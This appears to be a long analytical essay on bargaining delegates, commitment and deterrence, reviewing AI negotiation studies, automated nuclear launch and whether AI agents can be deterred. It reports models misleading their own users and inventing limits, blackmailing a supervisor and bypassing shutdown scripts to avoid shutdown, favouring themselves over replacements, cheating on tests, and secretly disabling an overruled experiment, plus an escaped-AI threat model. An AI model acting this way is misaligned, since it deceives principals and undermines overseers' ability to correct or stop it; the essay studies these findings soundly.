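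The delegate seems averse to a failed deal, perhaps more so than its principal would be. The prompts gave failure a value of zero, and any price within the limits was worth more than that, so a delegate that gives way to avoid failure is still following its instructions. It is bargaining like the owner of the worthless asset, for whom any price was better than no sale. But failure was worth zero to both sides, and only the better-informed one gave way.

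Agreement gets harder when more than two people are involved. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested everyday tasks in which several users' agents had to share something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, and some overrode other users' requests. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. These users did not come to bargain, and much of the trouble was poor coordination, but the results suggest that near-certain agreement between two delegates is weak evidence of how a negotiation among ten would go.

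### With the principal in the conversation

In most of these experiments, the delegate received its instructions and then negotiated without further input. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what changes when the principal stays involved. They compared 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, half with a user and half without. The games included haggling over a bicycle, splitting $100, and dividing food, water and firewood between two campers.

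The delegate's prompt contained everything about the principal's preferences unless there was a user, in which case the delegate had to ask the user about them. It could talk to the user privately before the first offer and between offers, and it needed the user's consent to finalize a deal. Only the delegate's side ever had a user, played by another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

Payouts were 13.7 per cent higher on average with a user. The increase was 35.8 per cent in a simple sale and 25.9 per cent in the split of $100. Payouts did not increase significantly in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods. To do well in those games, the two sides have to find swaps that suit them both, as Bill and Jack did in Nash's example, and a tougher stance doesn't help much with that.

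Delegates working with a user conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9 for those working alone. In several games they also opened with more extreme offers. So the delegates working alone had been settling sooner than they needed to.

Two further versions of the experiment show that about half of the gain came from the user's opening briefing and the rest from the user's later answers and decisions. When the user was present but answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", payouts barely changed (−0.3 per cent). When the user took part in the opening conversation and then became passive, payouts rose by 7.0 per cent. Human representatives often bargain harder because their own side is watching, but the user's presence alone did not raise these models' payouts.

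The user was itself a capable model, so the experiment may partly compare one negotiator with two. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the Claude models tested, gained the most from consulting the user, at 19.0 per cent, which is consistent with the second model's skill explaining the gains. But GPT-5.6 Terra gained 9.6 per cent from consulting a copy of itself, so access to a stronger model can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7 per cent, which could be chance. Human users might give vaguer advice than these models or be more willing to settle.

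The gains also came largely at the expense of the other side. When two parties bargain over a single price, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so two involved users couldn't both get the extra 35.8 per cent. They might only argue for longer, like the two firms whose volume bonuses cancelled out.

### Invented limits

Involving the user also led some delegates to present their principal's flexible preferences to the other side as fixed limits, which bears directly on commitment. Pan and colleagues measured this effect and call it preference hardening. In one negotiation, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and told the delegate not to invent a stricter one, but the delegate told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

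Preference hardening, in which a delegate presents its principal's preference as a firm limit, occurred in 2.92 per cent of negotiations without a user and 17.35 per cent with one. It resembles Schelling's tactic of claiming that an absent board of directors forbids concessions. But the delegate is free to accept less, so the claim works only if the other side believes it. The tactic brought little benefit here, since its correlation with payouts was only 0.08, and it could lose the principal a deal that they would gladly have accepted.

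Invented limits make real ones less convincing. Suppose one seller in ten has truly fixed a minimum price, and all of those sellers' delegates announce it. If 3 per cent of the other delegates falsely make the same claim, an announced limit is real about four times in five. If 17 per cent do, it is real only about two times in five, and the buyer has good reason to test it with a low offer, which hurts the sellers whose limits are real.

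Pan and colleagues also used another model to check the transcripts for plainer kinds of misconduct. Delegates misled or improperly pressured the other side in 2.6 per cent of cases without a user and 5.5 per cent with one. Longer conversations explained about a third of the increase. Some delegates threatened to go to other buyers, though the game had none.

More often, the delegates misled their own users. In 14.3 per cent of negotiations with a user, the delegate misreported the talks, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. One pushed its user to accept a price by saying that the seller refused to go lower, which the seller had never said. Another promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". The rate was 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the choice of model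 matters at least as much for honesty towards users as it does for prices.

Even the passive user, who added nothing to payouts, was misled in 8.6 per cent of negotiations. Misconduct of every kind was essentially unrelated to how much money the delegate made, so a principal who judges a delegate by its results will not detect it. Consent is also a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the user approves each deal based on what the delegate reports.

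### Training for profit

A company that wants a tougher delegate can train the model on the money it earns, as well as instructing it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how honest their models were without such training, then tried it. A judge model that could see both sides' true limits scored the informed delegate from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading anyone. Before the training, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. They often misled but seldom lied outright. One seller that could have accepted $1.29 for its goods called $1.95 a "fair price".

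The untrained models gained nothing visible from this dishonesty, since the informed side still got the smaller share. Training for profit made the models better at getting good deals but also less honest, even though it rewarded only profit and not deception. Because both changes happened together, the result doesn't prove that the extra lies produced the extra profit. Still, a firm that buys the most profitable delegate may also be buying the least truthful one.

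When the researchers trained both sides at once, the models became aggressive. Sellers gained more than buyers, and the two sides together earned less than untrained models had. Any deal in these scenarios produces the full gain, whatever the price, so the lower total means that more talks failed. Training overcorrected the untrained delegates' tendency to agree too quickly for their principals' good.

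### Capable delegates and broken bargains

Skill and a clear objective don't remove the need for commitment. Suppose a seller can spend 30 adapting a product so that it is worth 50 to one particular buyer and nothing to anyone else. Once the seller has spent the money, any price above zero is better for it than no sale, and the Nash bargaining solution puts the price at 25, which doesn't cover the 30. A seller who foresees this won't adapt the product, and the two sides forgo a joint gain of 20. Economists call this the hold-up problem. One possible remedy is an option, a contract signed beforehand that gives one side the right to trade later at an agreed price.

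*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in 1,440 games of this kind under five sets of contract rules. Both models are far more capable than those in Project Deal. Each model saw the other's moves but not its reasons. In these games, options did not prevent hold-up when the two sides could renegotiate them.

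A human seller might reject an offer of 25 out of anger, as responders do in the ultimatum game, and a buyer who expected this would offer more. A seller's delegate told only to maximise profit has no reason to reject the offer, so a buyer's delegate that accounts for this has no reason to raise it.

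## Are threats more believable when a machine will carry them out?

A delegate that only maximises its principal's payoff cannot credibly threaten to do something that would lower that payoff. The defender in the threat game could instead give a machine a fixed rule, such as "if they cross, punish", that applies regardless of losses. In *Out of the Loop* (2025), the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz apply this idea to nuclear weapons and test it on members of the British public and Parliament. They published a revised version as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

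### From a ruinous threat to a believable one

Their argument has four steps.

1. A country that fires a nuclear weapon at a rival able to fire back risks its own destruction. Once its threat has failed, it does better not to carry it out.
2. The rival can work this out, so it doubts the threat as long as the decision rests with a person who fears that destruction.
3. A computer gives no weight to the destruction unless someone programs it to.
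4. If the rival knows that a computer will decide, it should therefore expect the launch.

Some historical evidence supports the first two steps. Sechser and Fuhrmann, whose 2017 study Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear threats are useful for more than self-defence. They think this is because such threats are hard to make believable.

The third step depends on the computer's objective. A launch system designed to minimise deaths on its own side would hold fire for the same reasons a president would. A system following a simple launch rule would not hold fire for those reasons. If the system learned its behaviour from data, even its designers may not know how much the consequences affect its decisions.

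The fourth step assumes that people will build the system, switch it on and leave it on. A defender that would never order a launch itself can still sensibly switch on a machine that would. If it does so before any crossing and the challenger then stays back, the defender gets 0 instead of −20. This assumes that the machine never fires by mistake and that the challenger always heeds the warning.

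### Officers with the authority to launch

Before computers could carry out threats, governments could hand the decision to another person. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling writes that a common way to make a response credible, when the original decision-maker might shrink from it, is to give authority to a military commander "of known motivation". He notes that people made the same case for giving nuclear weapons to European governments, which in some situations might seem more resolute than the United States.

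American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. The nuclear analyst Blair (1993) explains in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

An officer is less certain than a machine to carry out a threat. The officer still has to choose to launch and may refuse, for example because they have family in the target area. To judge whether the threat is believable, the other side also has to know the officer's motives, which are harder to establish than the officer's role.

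### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union automated much more of the process with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system for retaliating if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it, and used their accounts to explain an exercise that American intelligence had tracked on 13 November 1984.

The general staff first sent a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocked the missiles. The station could then act alone. If its instruments detected nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the general staff, it would assemble a launch order and transmit it through a buried antenna to special rockets. These would fly over the Soviet missile fields for half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles below would fire without any action by their crews. In the exercise, one such rocket relayed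 the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Accounts differ on how much Perimeter left to people. Blair says the station needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures". In an interview published by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said the system would pass the power to launch to a junior official in a bunker. In a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the decision also falls to a low-ranking bunker officer. If that officer was free to refuse, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the decision. In every account, someone senior also had to switch the system on during a crisis.

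Perimeter is a weak precedent for using automation to coerce a rival, partly because the Soviet Union kept it secret. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it came into service, didn't know about it, and a threat can't deter a rival who is unaware of it. The United States, by contrast, told Moscow about the command aircraft it kept in the air to make sure it could retaliate.

A country that has already suffered a massive nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, so its threat to retaliate is fairly believable as long as someone or something survives to give the order. Perimeter provided a way to give that order. If Russia used it to back an invasion, the system would also have to make up for a lack of will to carry out the threat.

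Thompson said the Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they were secretive about everything and partly because the Americans might have found a way to disable or trick it. But he thought the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leaders. If radar showed incoming missiles, they might have had ten minutes to decide whether to fire before they died. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the missiles were real, knowing that retaliation would follow if they were. His interviewer doubted this, since a state would normally publicise a deterrent. If Thompson is right, though, automation reduced the risk of a mistaken launch, because the system responded to actual explosions, which are harder to mistake than a radar signal.

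### The price of a false alarm

The Soviet leaders had good reason to fear a mistaken warning. On 26 September 1983, their early-warning system reported that American missiles were on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm. A machine programmed to launch on such a warning would have started a nuclear war.

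A punishment for a crossing that never happened is a false alarm, and the threat game can show how few of these a defender can afford. Suppose punishment is a thousand times worse than before, so that it costs the defender 30,000 and the challenger 60,000. A crossing still gains the challenger 20 and costs the defender 20. An automated system deters every crossing, but fires by mistake in a fraction f of crises. With the system, the defender loses 30,000f on average. Without it, the challenger crosses and the defender loses 20. Automation therefore pays only if

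30,000f < 20, or f < 1/1,500

With one false alarm in every 1,000 crises, the defender loses an average of 30 per crisis, which is worse than giving in every time. With the original punishment, which cost the defender 30, it could have tolerated false alarms in up to two thirds of crises. The limit also depends on how much a crossing would cost the defender. If that cost were 3,000, the defender could accept one false alarm in ten crises with the larger punishment.

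Nobody can measure a rate as low as one in 1,500 from experience. It would take about 4,500 crises without a false alarm to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate was below the limit. Engineers can run simulations instead, but these cover only the causes of error that somebody has thought to include. Schwartz and Horowitz add that there is very little real data on nuclear war for training a learning system.

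False alarms also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer guarantees safety. Let p be the chance of punishment after a crossing and f the chance of punishment without one. In the original game, crossing is worth 20 − 60p to the challenger, and staying back is now worth −60f instead of 0. The challenger stays back only if

p − f > 1/3

A system that punished 90 per cent of crossings but also fired in 60 per cent of crises where no crossing occurred would fail to deter. With the ruinous punishment, the gap between those two rates has to be only 20/60,000, or one in 3,000, so rare false alarms make little difference to whether the challenger crosses. But they do give the challenger a reason to hack or destroy the system before it can misfire.

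Keeping a person in the chain reduces the danger only if that person is willing to overrule the machine. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it with no other evidence, and afterwards told the researchers that there had been some. Researchers call this tendency automation bias. An officer in Petrov's position who had come to rely on a usually accurate system might well have passed its warning on.

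### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender can reduce the expected harm from false alarms by making punishment less likely. If a punished challenger would lose 60,000, a one-in-3,000 chance of punishment is enough to cancel a gain of 20, so certain punishment is a far larger threat than the defender needs.

Schelling's rule for such a threat is to choose the lowest probability of punishment that still deters. Suppose the defender's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing each time it detects a crossing. The challenger faces an average loss of 60, still three times what it would gain. The defender's average loss from a mistaken detection falls from 30,000 to 30, so the defender can tolerate mistakes in up to two thirds of crises.

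The smaller threat also protects a defender that has misjudged its opponent. Schelling notes that a large enough threat can still fail because the opponent has unusual preferences, did not understand the warning, has made a commitment of its own or cannot comply. If the system always fires, automation leaves the defender better off only when fewer than about one challenger in 1,500 crosses regardless. If it fires once in 1,000 crossings, that limit rises to 40 per cent.

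These figures assume that both sides treat a tiny chance of ruin as equivalent to a small certain loss, but real governments may not. A one-in-1,000 chance of nuclear war could frighten them much more than a certain loss of the same average size, or they might dismiss it altogether.

The defender can't get the same effect by saying "we may or may not retaliate", because the challenger will guess that a defender who still has the choice will choose not to. The uncertainty has to come from something the defender doesn't control. Schelling's ideal device is a box containing a roulette wheel, which spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Its owner shows the other side that the box will keep running until they comply and that nobody can stop it before then.

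Such a box suits compellence, because the threat starts to take effect before the other side has done anything new. The risk must be small enough for the owner to bear while waiting for an answer. At 1 per cent a week, the chance of disaster reaches about 10 per cent after ten weeks and 41 per cent after a year. In a footnote, Schelling suggests that a more automatic device may be less risky to use, because an opponent who knows the owner cannot stop it has less reason to hold out to see whether the owner will back down.

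Real crises contain a rougher version of this device. Armies on high alert misread signals, messages get lost and officers panic. Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He compares the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery towards the bottom. Two climbers roped together can both fall even if neither would jump.

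This helps to explain how a ruinous threat can work even when people keep some control over the machine. With the original punishment, deterrence failed if the defender's override worked more than two thirds of the time. With the ruinous punishment, it fails only if the override works more than 2,999 times in 3,000, so even a challenger who is fairly sure that someone would stop the machine might not dare to cross.

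The roulette box puts pressure on the other side because it stops when they give in. A faulty launch system may misfire at any moment, whether or not the challenger stays back, so fear of it gives the challenger no such reason to do so.

### The Estonia experiments

No country is known to have used an automated launch system to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the argument with a hypothetical crisis. It is set in 2030, five years after the war in Ukraine ended. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which its NATO allies have promised to defend. Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces.

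In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The researchers told respondents in both versions that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, they added that intelligence had also confirmed the system was switched on.

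The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public, with about 400 reading each version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use after a NATO attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to defy the threat, with 20 per cent strongly opposing the use of missiles or aircraft, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But overall support for defying the threat stayed between 42 and 47 per cent.

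Participants in the first study read that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. For the second study, in February 2024, the researchers removed this sentence because a real system might allow an override. The roughly 1,060 members of the public who took part still found the automated threat more believable. The effect on their willingness to comply pointed the same way as before but was no longer statistically significant. Respondents may have been less afraid of a machine that someone could stop. The weaker result could also be chance, because effects of similar size can be significant in one study and not in another.

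In October 2024, the researchers presented the scenario to 117 members of Parliament. Each first read a vague warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then both nuclear threats in random order. The table gives their average answers, as Schwartz and Horowitz reported them in 2025.

| | Vague warning | Putin decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
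| Opposition to attacking (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Estimated chance of accidental use if NATO holds back | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The legislators found the automated threat no more believable than the ordinary one. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying it, a difference of roughly ten people. These answers don't fit the argument for automation, which is that people comply because they believe the threat more.

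Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations. The legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, partly because nobody can reason with a computer the way they can with a leader, and so preferred the safer course. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to voters for backing down. The survey didn't test either explanation. It did show that replacing the vague warning with Putin's explicit nuclear threat raised opposition to attacking by 0.39 points, more than the 0.18 points that automating the threat added.

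In the first public study, automation added more than 13 points to the estimated chance of accidental use if NATO held back, at least as much as it added to the estimated chance of use after a NATO attack. In the terms of the threat game, p and f rose together, so the gap between them did not grow. For the legislators, the gap was about 12 points when Putin decided and 11 when the machine did. Respondents who compared only the two risks would have had no more reason to give in to the machine than to Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might encourage the other side to back down, but by these estimates backing down would not remove the added danger.

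Some of the public did become more reluctant to fight, so they may have been responding to general dread instead of comparing risks. In the first study, how believable people found the threat accounted for just over a quarter of automation's effect on compliance. The gap may also have widened for some individuals without showing in the averages.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe the changes in attitude as "meaningful but modest". The effects could be smaller in a real crisis, because survey respondents were told that the system was on, while a real adversary would have to judge whether it was. A government would gain by claiming to have automated its weapons without doing so. Even a government that had automated them would be unlikely to prove it by sharing the code, since an enemy could search the code for weaknesses. If the British government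 thought such a claim was equally likely to be true or a bluff, the 12.3-point effect might shrink to about 6 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz think that leaders would be more convincing if they announced publicly that a machine will carry out their threat, because the announcement puts their reputation at risk. They also think others would more readily believe the claim if it came from a country losing a war or an autocrat who distrusts the army. Those same circumstances might tempt a leader to switch on a real system before anyone had tested it properly.

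The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding treaty against automated launch, although they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

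## Can an AI delegate that cannot be hurt be deterred?

Respondents in the Estonia surveys judged a threat made by a machine. If the challenger leaves its decisions to an AI delegate, the defender's threat has to influence a machine instead of a person. The defender can threaten the delegate's principal, but the principal's loss affects the outcome only if the delegate takes it into account.

### From the threat to the decision

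A threat against the principal can deter the delegate only if the delegate notices it, believes it, gives enough weight to the principal's loss, and has the authority to comply.

A delegate may fail to notice a threat for mundane reasons. A government may announce its threat on television while the rival's delegate reads only the messages in its own negotiation. A delegate on guard against hostile instructions hidden in its messages might discard a genuine ultimatum. A delegate may also fail to read a threat in its own inbox. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, put Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, in situations where it could protect its goal only by doing harm. The more of the situation it had to discover for itself, the less often it did harm, mostly because its runs ended without a decision and much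 less because it refused.

The best evidence for the other steps comes from an experiment with fines. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve AI purchasing agents choose a supplier of toner cartridges for a company. A state regulation called for a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Most versions of the prompt also described a fine for the company. The agents mentioned the regulation in 96 per cent of the cases in which they broke it, so they rarely overlooked it.

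When the fine was small and an audit unlikely, reading that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12 to 80 per cent. The stated fine was the same, so the news probably made the fine more believable, though it may also have suggested how firms are supposed to behave.

A delegate can also take a threat seriously but lack permission to give in. When the prompt included a board policy that put cost first, five of the twelve models complied at most 4 per cent of the time, regardless of the size of the fine. The board had in effect already decided to risk the fine, so anyone who wanted these models to comply would have had to threaten the board. Lack of authority hinders compellence more than deterrence, because a delegate may need permission to pay money or withdraw troops but rarely needs it to do nothing.

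### How much the loss has to count

Suppose the challenger's delegate counts the gain of 20 from crossing in full, but multiplies its principal's loss of 60 by a weight w. If it puts the chance of punishment at p, crossing is worth

20 − 60wp

to the delegate, which stays back only if wp is above one third. At a one-half chance of punishment, w has to exceed two thirds. A delegate that counts half the loss will cross, because it values crossing at 5, while its principal loses 10 on average.

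| Weight on the principal's loss | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | no chance is high enough |
| 1/2 | above 67% |
| 1 | above 33% |
| 2 | above 17% |
| 4 | above 8% |

A larger penalty can make up for a low weight, but nothing makes up for a weight of zero.

A principal might choose a low weight w on purpose. If the defender can see that w is below one third, it knows its threat won't work, and the challenger gains 20 unopposed, like Schelling's fully insured driver. But if the defender has already automated its punishment, the two machines carry out their instructions and the principals end up with −40 and −50.

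The opposite error is to give threats too much weight. A delegate with a weight of 4 stays back when the chance of punishment is 10 per cent, although crossing would have been worth 14 to its principal. It is also an attractive target for extortion. Suppose someone threatens to inflict a loss of 60 unless the delegate pays, and the delegate sees a 10 per cent chance that the threat will be carried out. A delegate with a weight of 1 will pay up to 6, and one with a weight of 4 will pay up to 24. If the threat costs 10 to prepare, it is worth making only against the second delegate. An extortionist who finds this weakness in a commercial model can try the same threat on everyone the model represents. The risk is plausible, since some language models yield even to threats that are pointless to carry out.

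Okamoto and colleagues' tests with fines give some idea of how much weight real models give to a penalty. An uncertified supplier saved the company $2,400. The largest fine was $7,200, so a delegate that counts it in full should comply if the chance of a fine is above one third, the same threshold as in the threat game. The smallest fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, which is never worth avoiding on cost alone. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour roughly matched this calculation. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, the model complied 34 per cent of the time when the fine was small and unlikely, and 100 per cent when it was large and likely.

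But it also complied 100 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no fine. The model seems to have treated the small fine as a price for disobeying rather than as part of a prohibition. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found the same effect in day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. Five of the twelve models obeyed the command every time even with the small fine.

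The prompt's wording could also outweigh the company's expected loss. Under a prompt in which using a certified supplier was "not mandatory", Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18 per cent of the time, even with the large, likely fine and an unchanged expected loss. A single weight therefore describes this model poorly, because the fine's effect on its choices depends on whether the prompt seems to permit the violation.

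### Whom to threaten

The defender can avoid some of these problems by threatening the principal before it deploys or instructs the delegate. The principal feels the whole loss, so the ordinary one-third threshold applies. It can forbid the delegate to cross, so the delegate doesn't have to understand the threat. The threat works only as well as the principal controls its delegate. At a one-half chance of punishment, the principal loses 10 on average each time the delegate crosses. If the delegate crosses against orders in one negotiation out of ten, the principal loses an average of 1 per negotiation, and it will still use the delegate if doing so saves more than that.

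A defender who makes a threat during the negotiation can respond to what has happened, but the threat then has to pass all four steps. A delegate that must ask its principal before deciding may pass the threat on, but it may also distort it. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, some delegates distorted the other side's position when they reported it to their own users.

The defender could also penalise the delegate itself, for instance by having it shut down or barred from a market. This is partly a threat against the principal, who would lose a useful delegate. It adds further deterrence only if the delegate has been given assets to forfeit or has an objective that treats its own shutdown as a loss. Training might produce such an objective by accident.

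### Blackmail and audits

The best-known evidence that such a delegate might be deterred comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the scenario that drew the most attention. Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

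*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) built on these experiments to test whether the prospect of an audit would deter the blackmail. It tested Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and R1, which were among the leading models of 2025 but have since been replaced by newer ones. The prompt gave the probability of an audit as 0, 5, 10, 50 or 95 per cent. Harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points as the stated probability rose.

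The models may have held back to avoid a penalty. They held back more as detection became more likely, as we would expect if they treated detection as a loss. Their written reasoning also discussed the probability of detection more as it rose.

The models could instead have taken the stated chance of an audit as a clue to what their operator wanted. A 95 per cent chance implies that somebody cares about their conduct, while a chance of zero can read as permission. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, give some support to this explanation. They set coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so that an agent could pass every test only by cheating. In half of the attempts, the prompt included a warning that a human auditor would review every change. Across the five models in the preregistered test, the warning had no statistically significant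 effect after correction for multiple tests, but it did seem to influence particular models. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97 per cent of attempts without the warning and 75 per cent with it. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without it and 26 of 60 with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus hardly changed.

A plain one-sentence instruction worked far better. The researchers told seven models that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of them cheated in 280 attempts. The agents' reasoning had recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of the earlier cases of cheating, so misunderstanding can't explain that cheating. They had apparently judged that passing the tests mattered more than following the specification.

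Asking a model what would deter it doesn't help much. In hypothetical dilemmas, GPT-5.6 never gave the risk of getting caught as its main reason for refusing a shortcut, while DeepSeek and Qwen often did. But of the three, only GPT-5.6 responded to the auditor.

Mentioning audits may also have changed the models' behavior by making them suspect a test. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* checked this by telling the models that the scenario was an evaluation. Sonnet 4 then behaved about as well as it did under a high audit probability, so suspicion of a test could explain the whole effect of audits on that model. R1 improved partly. Opus 4 barely changed, so its response to audits needs another explanation.

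The three explanations probably apply in different proportions to different models. A better test of fear would hold the audit probability fixed and vary only the size of the penalty, because the size should make no difference to a model that is merely taking a hint. Okamoto and colleagues varied the size and likelihood of their fines together, so their results can't distinguish fear from taking a hint.

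*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* also used harm to others as a consequence, such as layoffs in the engineering team or the deactivation of other AI agents. The models generally acknowledged these consequences but did not consistently change their behaviour. This suggests that threats against a principal may not work well, since they depend on the delegate caring about someone else's loss. However, the engineers were not the models' principal in the way that the company was the purchasing agents' principal. Some of those agents did respond to fines on the company.

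### Do models act as if they had something to lose?

A model that blackmails a supervisor to avoid shutdown acts as if it had a stake in its own survival, but it may be trying to keep doing its job. Lynch, Wright and colleagues tried to rule out this second motive by giving the models no explicit goal and telling them that their replacement had the same goals. Most models still used blackmail. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, poor reasoning about the company's interests, and the models' distrust of the set-up.

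Unfinished work explains more of the results in a simpler experiment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In the version Thorstad describes, the models were working through maths problems when they learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

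Thorstad reports that Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, found that resistance to shutdown disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted such a shutdown more.

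Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for self-preservation without asking models about it. Each of 23 models read the same test scores for an installed AI system and a slightly better replacement, once as the installed system and once as the replacement. They counted a model as biased in a scenario when it recommended keeping the installed system in the first role but switching in the second. Thirteen of the 23 did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios.

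A model might show this bias only because it argues for whichever side the prompt assigns it, as a lawyer would. To check, the researchers also asked the models to judge as outsiders. Models playing the replacement mostly made the same recommendations as they did as outsiders, but the most biased models recommended differently when they played the installed system. So the bias came mainly from resisting replacement. Still, the "self" that the model protected was a role it had received a moment earlier, and Migliarini and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't reveal underlying motives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the bias in only 3.5 per cent of scenarios, but when tested under its own name with real scores, it often agreed to be replaced by weaker models, so it may have been deferential rather than impartial.

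Other findings don't fit a survival motive well. Ozer and Nti's coding agents cheated more after repeated criticism for failing, but not when threatened with shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, which self-interest alone wouldn't explain. Jaipersaud and Creager had Qwen2.5-32B compare goals by importance and harms by severity. Without any appeal to a survival motive, these two ratings together accounted for over half of the variation in whether the model chose harm. Giving it a more important goal made it more likely to do so. If other models work this way, a threat can deter them by making an action seem more harmful, whether or not they care about surviving.

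Developers can also train much of this behaviour away. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers still found misconduct in new scenarios that they had deliberately searched for. In one, a research team overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro's objections to an experiment on another model, and Gemini secretly disabled the experiment in 11 of 20 runs.

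A defender therefore can't assume that a delegate will act to avoid being shut down. If it does, threatening to shut it down may backfire. In the blackmail scenario, the supervisor had not threatened anyone, and the plan to replace the model was enough to prompt the blackmail.

### An AI that answers to nobody

An AI that has escaped human control has no principal to threaten. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) argues that deterrence might make no sense against such an AI. Deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and according to the paper, a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share those incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power, sanctions, lawsuits and even military force might lose their effect.

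The first part of this argument is weak. A highly capable AI should be able to perceive a threat and work out its consequences. If it is self-preserving, it has something to lose, and it needs nobody's permission to comply. It also doesn't have to feel pain to be deterred, because others can threaten whatever it is trying to achieve. The claim about copies is much stronger. If nobody can destroy enough copies to matter, or reach anything else the AI values, there is no punishment to threaten it with.

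The claim that an AI will try to preserve itself is an assumption. Its defenders argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI continues to exist. Thorstad replies that an AI may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would hinder many of them. Showing that survival helps with one goal doesn't show that the AI will put survival first. The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the models in Schlatter and colleagues' maths task weren't doing anything dangerous.

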